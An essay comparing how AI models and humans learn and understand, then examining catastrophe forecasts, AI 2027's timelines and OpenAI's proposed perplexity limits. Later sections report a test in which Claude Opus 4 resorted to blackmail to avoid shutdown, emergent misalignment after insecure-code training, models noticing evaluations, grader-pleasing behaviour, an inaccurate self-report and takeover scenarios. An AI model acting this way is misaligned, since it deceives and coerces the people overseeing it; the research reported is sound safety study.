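The size of the genome limits how much information evolution can have passed on. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds and so takes two bits to store, for a total of about 775 megabytes. GPT-3's parameters take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, about 450 times as much. Storing one bit for each of 10¹⁴ synapses would take about 16,000 times as much space as the whole genome, and most of the genome isn't specific to the brain. The roughly 35 million single-letter differences between human and chimpanzee DNA amount to less than 9 megabytes.

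So the genome can't contain anything like a trained network's parameters, and it certainly contains no English. It can contain a rough wiring plan, rules for changing synapses, drives such as hunger and curiosity, and a few expectations about objects and other creatures. These can help an animal a great deal. A foal, for example, can stand within hours of birth. In AI, the closest equivalents are the training program and the network's design, which also take up very little space. Researchers found them through years of trial and error, which nobody counts as training compute.

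The reply is therefore partly right, but it also counts against the view that only more data will help. If evolution's contribution fits into less than a gigabyte, then there is a compact learning procedure that learns from only 100 million words. Researchers might find a similar procedure, although evolution needed an enormous search to find its own.

### World models and experience

Yann LeCun thinks the main problem is the kind of data models learn from. He calculates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, based on about 16,000 waking hours and optic nerves that carry roughly 2 megabytes a second. Llama 3's training text comes to 6 × 10¹³ bytes, at four bytes per token. By this count the child has had more data than the model, which makes the child look much less efficient, but the child's data shows how objects move, fall and break. However, blind children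 learn to speak and reason without any of this visual data, which weakens the argument. Video is also highly repetitive, so its size in bytes exaggerates how much a child can learn from it.

LeCun's alternative is a world model, which predicts what will happen next given an action. In his design, one network turns each scene into a short list of numbers, and another predicts the list for the next scene. This avoids predicting every pixel of a video, which would waste most of the computation on details such as the movement of leaves. The system can then predict the results of several actions and choose the one whose predicted result is closest to its goal. Meta's V-JEPA 2, from 2025, learned from more than a million hours of video and about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then direct robot arms to pick up and place objects in laboratories it had no data from.

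This is good evidence that the approach works for simple physical tasks, but it isn't good evidence that language models can't acquire world models too. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that models often identified what a single action did but misunderstood the game as a whole, much as LeCun would predict. By September, GPT-6 Astra was writing down compact rules for each game and using them to plan. ARC Prize cautions that its games lack the complexity of the real world, where LeCun's argument is strongest.

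Richard Sutton objects more to how models learn than to what they learn from. In the 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Sutton and David Silver argued that systems that imitate human writing can't go far beyond what people already know. They want agents that act over long periods, receive rewards from the world and never stop learning. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers partly meets this goal, and has already taken models beyond imitation in mathematics. But that learning also stops when the developer releases the model.

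LeCun has long doubted that AI systems can learn mostly from rewards, because each attempt yields so little information. AI labs' experience supports him, since their models need pretraining before reinforcement learning can produce its first successes. Sutton may still be right about what should come after pretraining.

### Copies that pool what they learn

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to develop backpropagation and left Google in 2023, once assumed that making models more like brains would make them better, but came to suspect that digital networks already have the better way of learning. He reasons that large models have perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a brain but know far more facts than any person, so backpropagation may be better than the brain at packing knowledge into connections. The brain has far more connections but little experience to set them. Chinchilla was trained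 on 20 tokens for each parameter, whereas a child hears about one word for every million synapses.

Digital networks can also pool what they learn. A thousand identical copies can each train on different text, compute how their parameters should change, and all apply the average change, so every copy learns from all the text. People can't do this, because each brain is wired differently and one person's synaptic strengths would be useless in another's. They have to share knowledge through language, and Hinton estimates that a sentence carries about a hundred bits, whereas copies of a model the size of GPT-3 exchange 175 billion numbers at every training step.

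Every large training run depends on this advantage. It lets a model train on more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes, but it doesn't make the model learn more from each sentence. For now, the advantage also ends when training does. Copies that serve different users have fixed parameters, so they can pass on new information only through written notes until the developer collects the records and trains the next model on them.

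## Whether models understand what they process

A model could learn very differently from humans and still understand its subject. Whether current models do depends partly on what "understand" means, because a model can pass one test of understanding and fail another. Some researchers ask whether a model's words connect to anything outside language, which they call grounding. Others look inside the model for a working representation of its subject, such as the positions of the pieces in a game. A more practical test is whether the model reliably solves problems unlike those in its training data.

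### The octopus argument

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) argued that a system trained only on form, the words themselves, cannot learn what they mean. It defines meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something outside language.

They illustrate this with a story about two English speakers who live on separate desert islands and chat through an undersea telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it learns which replies tend to follow which messages. Then it cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. It handles small talk well, and when the islander describes a home-made coconut catapult, congratulations are a good enough reply. But when a bear attacks and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help,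 because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears, which weakens the story but doesn't refute the argument. The octopus had heard only two people chatting, whereas a language model has been trained on wilderness guides, so the octopus may have failed as much because it had too little text as because it had never encountered a bear.

The best reply is that text about the world carries much of the world's structure. A table of the distances between 100 cities has 4,950 entries, while a flat map needs only 200 coordinates. Someone who had never seen a map could use the table to work out where each city lies relative to the others. Only the map's position, its rotation and whether it was a mirror image would remain unknown. The true locations of three cities not in a line would settle all of these.

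Language models seem to learn some spatial relationships. In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick showed GPT-3 a few examples of how direction words apply to a small grid, and it could then apply related words that were not in the examples. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that a linear regression could recover the rough latitude and longitude of places from the internal activity of Llama 2 models.

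Bender and Koller are right that structure has to be tied to the world at some point. But their argument no longer covers the leading models. *Climbing towards NLU* defines a language model as a system trained only to predict strings, and developers now also train models on images and reward them for writing programs that work. If meaning also requires an intention to communicate, no test of ability can settle whether a model has that intention.

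### A game board inside a network

In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on 20 million random games of Othello, each written as a list of squares. The transformer was never given the board or the rules, yet almost every move it predicted was legal. They then trained a second network, called a probe, to determine from the transformer's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. At its best, the probe was wrong on about 2% of squares.

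A probe can find information that a network never uses. To rule this out, Li and colleagues altered the network's activity so that the probe would classify one disc as the other colour. The network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board. This is good evidence that predicting sequences can produce an internal model of whatever generates them, at least for a small game with simple rules and a huge number of examples.

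Vafa and colleagues report a less encouraging result with planets in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer the size of a small GPT-2 on simulated solar systems, using up to 20 billion tokens, and it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. To test whether it had learned about gravity, they trained it a little further on a new task and examined how it extrapolated, a method they call an inductive bias probe. A network that had encoded Newton's law, under which the force between two bodies is proportional to m₁m₂/r², should need only a few examples of forces to predict the others correctly. This network predicted them incorrectly, and the formula that best described its answers was nonsense and changed with the sample of solar systems.

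Vafa and colleagues ran the same kind of test on Othello networks. When extrapolating, the networks tended to treat different boards as alike if they allowed the same legal next moves. This is compatible with Li's result, because a network's activity may contain the whole board even though its training task requires only the legal moves. The network may then rely on those moves when it learns something new. The difference matters in practice, since networks that did better on the test also learned new tasks about the same subject better.

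*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) tries to explain why gravity was missing by looking at inductive biases, the assumptions built into a network's design and training. One likely reason is that the network didn't need gravity. If it is given a long stretch of an orbit, it can fit an ellipse and extend it, as Kepler could before Newton explained the cause. So accurate prediction isn't enough to show that a network has found the mechanism. But this network was trained only on orbits, so the result may not apply to a language model trained on physics textbooks.

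### Planning and addition inside Claude

In March 2025 Anthropic traced some of the steps Claude 3.5 Haiku takes to produce its answers. Its researchers built a substitute for parts of the network that was easier to interpret, because its units tended to stand for recognisable ideas, and mapped which units influenced which. They then tested the map by strengthening or suppressing the corresponding activity in the original model.

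In one experiment, Claude planned a rhyme, though only one line ahead. Researchers asked it for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before Claude began the second line, units for "rabbit" were already active, and it wrote a line that ended with that word. When the researchers suppressed those units, Claude wrote a different line, which ended in "habit".

To add 36 and 59, Claude used two paths at once. One estimated the answer, and the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. If the estimate narrows the answer to ten consecutive numbers, only one of them ends in 5. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude described the school method of carrying the one, which was not the method it had used.

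These experiments are better evidence about language models than the ones on board games or orbits, because Anthropic traced a model that people were using. But they are selective, since the method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and even then it captured only part of the computation.

### Problems outside the training data

In *Breaking news*, Marcus repeats a claim he has made since 1998, that neural networks generalise among examples like those they trained on but have trouble beyond them. In one of his early demonstrations, a network learned to copy binary numbers by training only on even ones, which all end in 0. Given 1111, it would typically answer 1110.

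The unit for the last digit was always zero during training. Backpropagation changes a weight only when the sending unit is active, so that unit's outgoing weights never changed. A person shown the same examples would probably guess that the rule was to copy every digit.

In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, Marcus compares language models to a times table that stops at 12 × 12 and is no help with 13 × 14. He grants that models generalise a little, but points out that they multiplied four-digit numbers much better than six-digit ones. The tracing of Claude suggests a flaw in the comparison. Claude seems to use something like a table for last digits, but combining the table's 100 entries with a rough estimate lets it do a great many sums that were not in its training data.

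The sceptics' best-known experiment comes from *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper Apple researchers published in June 2025. They tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing difficulty. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Models solved small versions, but their accuracy fell to zero at around ten discs. They also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles neared the difficulty at which they failed, and giving them the solution procedure hardly helped.

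Solving the Tower of Hanoi with n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten discs. A model that got 99.9% of moves right would finish the ten-disc puzzle without an error only about 36% of the time, and one that got 99% right would almost never finish it. The models' collapse on larger puzzles therefore doesn't show that they lacked the method. Critics added that the largest versions needed more text than the models could write, and that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. When asked to write a program that prints the moves, rather than list the moves themselves, models could handle larger stacks.

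In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus calls the replies weak and notes that the most widely shared one was an AI-generated joke full of errors. But its point about unsolvable puzzles is correct. Apple's more telling result is that one model made about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but no more than five in a river-crossing puzzle, perhaps because the web has fewer worked examples of the river-crossing puzzle. Length can't explain the difference, since the river-crossing solution is much shorter.

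Marcus also reports a 2026 experiment by Timothy Duggan and colleagues at Tufts University, who tested robots on a version of the Tower of Hanoi. A system that combined a neural network with a conventional planning program solved the three-block task 95% of the time, against 34% for the best system without a planner. On a four-block task that none of the systems had trained on, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the systems without a planner never did. This fits his claim well, though he acknowledges that the hybrid was designed for this kind of puzzle.

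### The mathematics of 2026

Open problems are a harder test than puzzles, since a model can't have memorised a solution that nobody had found. In 2026 AI systems settled several of the most famous:

| Month | Problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May | Unit distance conjecture | Disproved by an OpenAI model |
| July | Jacobian conjecture | False in three or more dimensions |
| September | Navier–Stokes problem | The standard equations of fluid flow can break down |
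| November | Riemann hypothesis | Proved |
| December | Invariant subspace problem | Settled by a counterexample |

The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* (Marcus, 2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement, which says mathematicians had believed for nearly 80 years that the best arrangements look roughly like square grids. The model found arrangements with more pairs one unit apart.

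The Jacobian conjecture is about functions built from polynomials that move points around in space. It held that if such a function passes a certain test for not flattening or folding space around any point, another polynomial function can reverse it. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to find a formula that passes the test but can't be reversed, according to SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula*. The two-dimensional case is still open.

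The mathematician Andrew Blumberg was unimpressed that AI found this polynomial. In The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery*, he says this is exactly what he would expect of AI, because there are too many polynomials for people to check but not for machines. In August, Schneier (2026) judged in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* that AI models are nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians, citing Claude's failed attempt at the Riemann hypothesis among other evidence. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that in this attempt Claude still raised the proven share of zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%.

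The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all zeros of the Riemann zeta function except the negative even integers have a real part of one half. This makes it possible to estimate very precisely how many primes are below a given number. Hardly anyone expected a proof so soon. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that skilled forecasters had put the chance of another Millennium Prize problem being solved by the end of the year at 10%, and that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050.

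On November 20 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent programs had checked the proof.

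Alpöge says he chose the approach, which combined two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting. In the note thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he says Claude "far outpaced" him near the finish. Claude suggested the step he found most astonishing, a decision about how long a chain of constructions to use.

### Which sceptical claims survive

The claim that models can only recombine examples close to their training data can no longer be defended in any useful sense. Most human mathematics is made of known kinds of step, so the claim isn't rescued by the fact that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is too. Blumberg's objection doesn't apply either, because no search through a list of candidates could have settled the hypothesis. The problem also wasn't picked afterwards because it suited AI. As thezvi's post points out, people had been naming it as a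 warning sign for decades.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the proof truly amazing but doubts that AI could have produced it alone, since an exceptional mathematician guided the work for months. That was a fair reading in November, but twelve days after the proof, Anthropic released a solution to the invariant subspace problem, which asks whether every operator of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space leaves some smaller part of the space unchanged. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that Anthropic credits the work to an internal Claude model, and that staff read and confirmed it and improved the presentation. Go Check Yourself rebuilt the formal proof from scratch, and the proof passed three separate checkers.

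Marcus also compares the Riemann proof to Deep Blue's victory at chess, a feat of brute force that didn't generalise. The two systems are very different, since Deep Blue could only play chess and Claude is a general-purpose language model. But Claude's success with the proof might not generalise either. Alpöge and Claude relied on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics, and Marcus points out that medicine and business have nothing like either.

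Automatic checking makes an unreliable system useful. Suppose a model finds a valid argument for some step only once in a thousand attempts on average. In a thousand attempts, it has a 63% chance of finding at least one, and the checker will pick it out. Without a checker, a user would have to find it among hundreds of plausible failures. A checker can't supply ideas, though, so the model must still contribute a lot to a long proof.

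The sceptical claim that has held up best is that models are unreliable on ordinary work. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. It also tends to produce what an automatic grader would reward, whether or not that matches the request. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Marcus predicted something like this in February 2025. *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* argued that reasoning models would do best in maths and coding, where developers can generate large amounts of verified data.

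His broader claim, that neural networks need help from conventional programs, is partly right in practice. Infobae's *"La gran mentira" de la IA* (2026) reports that he accuses every company of now surrounding its models with such programs and refusing to admit it. When Anthropic accidentally published the code of its programming assistant, Claude Code, in March, researchers estimated that 98.4% of it was infrastructure around a simple loop in which the model requests an action and the program carries it out. But lines of code are a poor measure of where the ability comes from, because the infrastructure manages permissions, tools and memory, while the model supplies the knowledge of the subject.

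The Oxford mathematician James Maynard notes in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that people don't yet fully understand the Riemann proof themselves. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the proof would fill about 60,000 pages and that Alpöge suspects most of it is unnecessary. His original figure of 250,000 pages, which Marcus repeats, was a joke. If understanding includes being able to explain an argument to others, neither Claude nor Alpöge has yet shown that they understand this proof.

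### Predicting human choices

A model could also be humanlike in its behaviour, including its mistakes. Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025) built Centaur to test how closely a model could match human behaviour. They further trained Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on more than ten million choices made by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments.

They then tested it on people whose choices they had left out of the training data. Centaur's average loss per choice was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular kinds of experiment. These losses mean that Centaur typically assigned a probability of 64% to the option a person chose, while the specialised models assigned it 57%. Centaur also predicted choices well when the researchers changed the story around a task, for example by replacing spaceships with magic carpets.

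Critics objected that predicting people's choices doesn't show that the model makes them in the way people do. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur could recall 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, while most people manage about seven. A model of the human mind should fail where people fail, even in experiments it wasn't fitted to. The same objection applies to the planets, where a network made accurate predictions without having found the cause. Models and people also seem to use different mechanisms for language. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* found that the parts of a model responsible for different grammatical tasks hardly overlap, whereas people use a single language network for them.

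Centaur is therefore good evidence that human choices are more predictable than psychologists' theories had suggested, but weak evidence that language models think like people. It may also help psychologists find better theories.

### A profile of abilities

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, compared models with people ability by ability. They defined artificial general intelligence as matching the range and skill of a well-educated adult, and took ten broad abilities from a long-established theory of human intelligence. Each is worth 10 points:

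| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics and zero for forming lasting memories, a profile no healthy adult has. The paper gives no credit for long prompts or searchable notes, which it treats as ways of working around the missing memory. That is reasonable when comparing models with people, but it understates what a model can do with such aids, as the later ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest.

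Weighting the abilities equally is also a choice, and the total can hide a weakness that would stop a system from doing a job. Skill beyond the level of a well-educated adult earns no extra points. GPT-5 already had all 10 points for mathematics in 2025, so a model that proved the Riemann hypothesis would score no higher in mathematics than GPT-5.

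## What the disputes imply for forecasts of catastrophe

A forecast of catastrophe combines two estimates: how likely dangerously capable AI is to exist by a certain date, and how likely it is to lead to extinction, loss of control or permanent tyranny if it does. Ignoring any delay between the two events, the forecast is the product:

P(catastrophe by date T) = P(capable AI by T) × P(catastrophe, given capable AI)

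The numbers in this table are invented:

| Forecaster's view | Capable AI by the date | Catastrophe if it arrives | Catastrophe by the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original view, for 2035 | 60% | 20% | 12% |
| Comes to doubt scaling, for 2035 | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Comes to think AI will share human values, for 2035 | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| Doubts scaling, for 2070 | 90% | 20% | 18% |

Forecasters who doubt scaling and forecasters who trust the AI's values both halve their estimate of the risk of catastrophe by 2035, but only trust in the AI's values lowers the estimate for the period after capable AI exists. If scaling works but is slow, the danger comes later.

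A delay could also change the second estimate, because people would have more time to prepare. Suppose the 60% splits evenly between arrival before 2030, with a 30% chance of catastrophe, and arrival between 2030 and 2035, with a 10% chance. The total is again 12%. If the whole 60% fell in the later period, the total would drop to 6%, although capable AI would be just as likely by 2035.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts most weight on the second estimate, arguing that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. thezvi agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but finds no explanation of why Amodei believes Anthropic can build much stronger systems safely, or that it would notice if it couldn't.

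### AI 2027 and its moving dates

The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. It depends heavily on trend lines. According to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*, AI agents in the scenario fully automate programming and AI research by 2027, then build ever more intelligent versions of themselves. In one possible ending, they destroy humanity by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres. Gary Marcus called the scenario a work of fiction.

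The group, now called the AI Futures Project, has revised its dates several times, and its forecasts use different milestones. An automated coder is an AI that a company would keep even if that meant losing all its human software engineers. A superhuman AI researcher is one that a company would choose over the best human researchers working without AI.

| Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI automates programming and AI research by 2027 |
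| January 2026 | Automated programming in the early 2030s, superintelligence in 2034 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the authors think a superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 |

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace the AI 2027 scenario had predicted. They later raised that estimate to about 75%.

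The forecast then moved earlier again, mainly because of METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, report that Kokotajlo shortened the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80% time horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The second change removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months, and is based on a judgement about what the job requires rather than on the trend. By August the group preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers instead. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge that it is unclear whether any finite time horizon would be enough.

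The November change came mostly from METR's review of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take it to mean that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast, which would put reality five months ahead of the original scenario. Their simple extrapolations put a superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. When they ran their full model and kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median was February 2027.

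February 2027 is the least convincing of these dates. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the fastest in the group, such a speed-up by November had less than a 4% chance in the model, so the new median comes from simulations that the forecasters had recently considered very unlikely. They don't yet know why the model was wrong. They also rely on METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the speed-up was 1.3 times, the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be only 1.24 times.

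Evidence that scaling is slowing would therefore count directly against this forecast. But the scenario also requires the automated researchers to have the wrong goals, which can't be inferred from trend lines. Lifland and colleagues support this claim with a separate argument that companies are not on track to align such a system, meaning to make it reliably pursue the goals its developers intend.

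### Forecasts that would survive a slowdown

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI give no date for catastrophe in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their argument assumes only that somebody eventually builds superhuman AI with something like today's methods, and that its goals differ from ours. They argue that training rewards behaviour, and that many different goals can produce the same behaviour during training. As an analogy, evolution selected humans for having children, yet humans invented contraception. They conclude that an AI far more capable than people, with different goals, would take the resources people need to live.

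An end to scaling would not affect this argument if somebody eventually found another way to build superhuman AI. The dispute is about the second factor. Developers can test a model and retrain it, whereas evolution had no way to inspect or correct its products. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers get no second attempt with a system that can defeat them. This reply has become harder to dismiss because recent models increasingly detect when somebody is testing them, and OpenAI expects the problem to get worse.

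Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that advances in AI ability don't quickly change the world. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy just as slowly, particularly where mistakes are dangerous, and people to keep control of important decisions. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, similarly says in HotNews.ro's article that enormous inertia in the real world will delay complete social change.

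This is a good argument against forecasts in which AI transforms the whole economy within a year or two. It is weaker against *AI 2027*, where the crucial adoption happens inside a few AI companies that already use their own models heavily. A criminal can also use AI to attack a hospital that hasn't adopted it. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that defenders can use AI too, and that society can prepare for attacks without knowing exactly what AI will be able to do. Their case therefore depends on how well institutions respond, and higher benchmark scores are weak evidence against it.

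In the essays *Foom & Doom* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects the most dangerous abilities to come from a later design that learns more like the brain, rather than from the language models most people worry about. Such a system might go from unimpressive to superhuman with little further research and far less compute than today's largest models use. On this view, a plateau in language models would not be reassuring, and trends in their abilities can't show when the danger will arrive. However, almost nothing observable now would count against the forecast, because nobody has built the system it describes.

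### Does a brain-like AI pose more risk or less?

If ability is enough to do harm, a model can be dangerous even if it is very unlike a brain, though some people infer the opposite. A person planning a cyberattack, for example, needs only a model that finds the flaw. Differences from the brain affect the risk if they leave a model without an ability it needs to cause harm, such as learning a job over several weeks. But testing for that ability is better than inferring its absence from how the model works.

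Others infer that a system unlike a brain must have alien goals. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called a pretrained model "an alien mind", but his main reason was that nobody can predict which abilities will emerge in it. The usual reply is that these models learned human concepts and norms, along with grammar, from human writing. Yudkowsky has answered with the example of an actress, who can play a drunk without being drunk; in the same way, a model could predict what kind people write without being kind itself.

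Some recent evidence supports the reply. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic used an automated audit to score four models for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better. The scores fell as the underlying pretrained models got stronger, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Jared Kaplan attributes this to stronger pretrained models generalising better from the training that teaches them how to behave. But he calls the evidence preliminary, because Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it was being tested. Four models are too few to show whether the scores fell because the models had better values or because they behaved better when they knew they were being tested.

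Other experiments suggest that models learn human concepts without reliably adopting human norms. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. The model then gave malicious answers to about 20% of selected questions unrelated to code, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class. The model apparently distinguished harmful intent from a harmless request, much as a person would, and generalised from the harmful intent.

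Anthropic found something similar that year when it placed models in a fictional company. A model read emails revealing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96% of the runs. Blackmail is a familiar human behaviour that appears often in human writing.

Byrnes's argument shows most clearly why resemblance to humans isn't automatically reassuring. Byrnes credits much of language models' decent behaviour to imitation of people. A brain-like system would instead plan whatever actions it expected to bring reward. People do this too, but they also have innate social drives, such as caring what others think of them. A developer who copied the brain's learning method without those drives could produce a system that resembled a brain more closely than a language model does but was far more ruthless.

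Reinforcement learning already moves language models some way in that direction. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and that faulty environments have contributed to some of its recent alignment incidents. The more a model's behaviour comes from reward, the less reassuring its origin in human text is. A brain score provides almost no information about what a model will do to get a reward.

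### When experts expect it

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports an April and May survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments). In November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave a much earlier date in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a later one in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

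| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, assuming it happens this century |
| The institute's superforecasters | The same | Median 2047, on the same assumption |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
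| Lifland and colleagues | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| thezvi | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |

Part of the gap comes from differences in the questions. Beating strong professionals in *every* non-physical occupation is a demanding test, because AI doesn't pass until it succeeds in the occupation that suits it least. The institute also asked its panel before AI settled several famous mathematical problems and before METR reviewed Anthropic. Patel, who earlier in the year would have put superintelligence most of a decade away, cites the speed of progress in mathematics as a major reason for revising that estimate.

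But some people who have seen the same evidence still disagree. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. Thezvi agrees that forecasts should move earlier but worries that some people are overreacting. The main dispute is whether progress on tasks a computer can check will spread to research judgement and other messy work. If it does, AI can speed up its own development, and the dates in forecasts that assume steady progress will be too late.

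The AI Futures Project's forecast dates moved from 2027 to the early 2030s and back within 20 months. Changing a forecast in response to evidence is reasonable, but swings of several years suggest that no single date is precise.

### Limiting development by perplexity

These disagreements would matter less if developers could agree to stop at some warning sign and wait until they had better safeguards. Regulators have mostly used training compute as the warning sign. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argued that compute is fairly easy to measure and is linked to risk, because more compute lowers loss, lower loss tends to make models more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which most of 2026's Claude models did not reach. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding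 that threshold in a single training run.

Under Pachocki's proposal, which OpenAI published in November 2026, developers would agree on a limit based on loss itself, measured as perplexity, together with other measurements. They would not cross it until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Pachocki supports using perplexity on the grounds that surprising new abilities come mainly from better pretraining, and that developers can measure perplexity before they know which abilities to test for.

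Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's unreleased November model scored 0.732. If log-perplexity kept falling at its 2026 pace of about 0.156 a year, OpenAI would reach that range within two and a half to four months. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki did not propose an initial limit or a date.

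Nobody can predict which abilities will appear at which loss, so it is hard to know where the limit should be. Not knowing the irreducible loss makes this harder. On OpenAI's code, a fall in loss from 0.73 to 0.70 would remove about 38% of what remained to be learned if the irreducible loss were 0.65, but about 7% if it were 0.30. Pachocki acknowledges that as models approach the irreducible loss, smaller improvements in perplexity will bring larger gains in intelligence.

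Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but has three objections to using it as a limit, which 机器之心 describes in detail. The most damaging is that loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan also expects developers to game the measure, perhaps without meaning to. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, or train the model partly on another objective. Either could make the loss look worse without weakening the finished model, and customers wouldn't care, because they don't pay for low loss. Making a finished model look worse on a broad index of ability is harder, because a developer would have to release a worse product or lie about the results.

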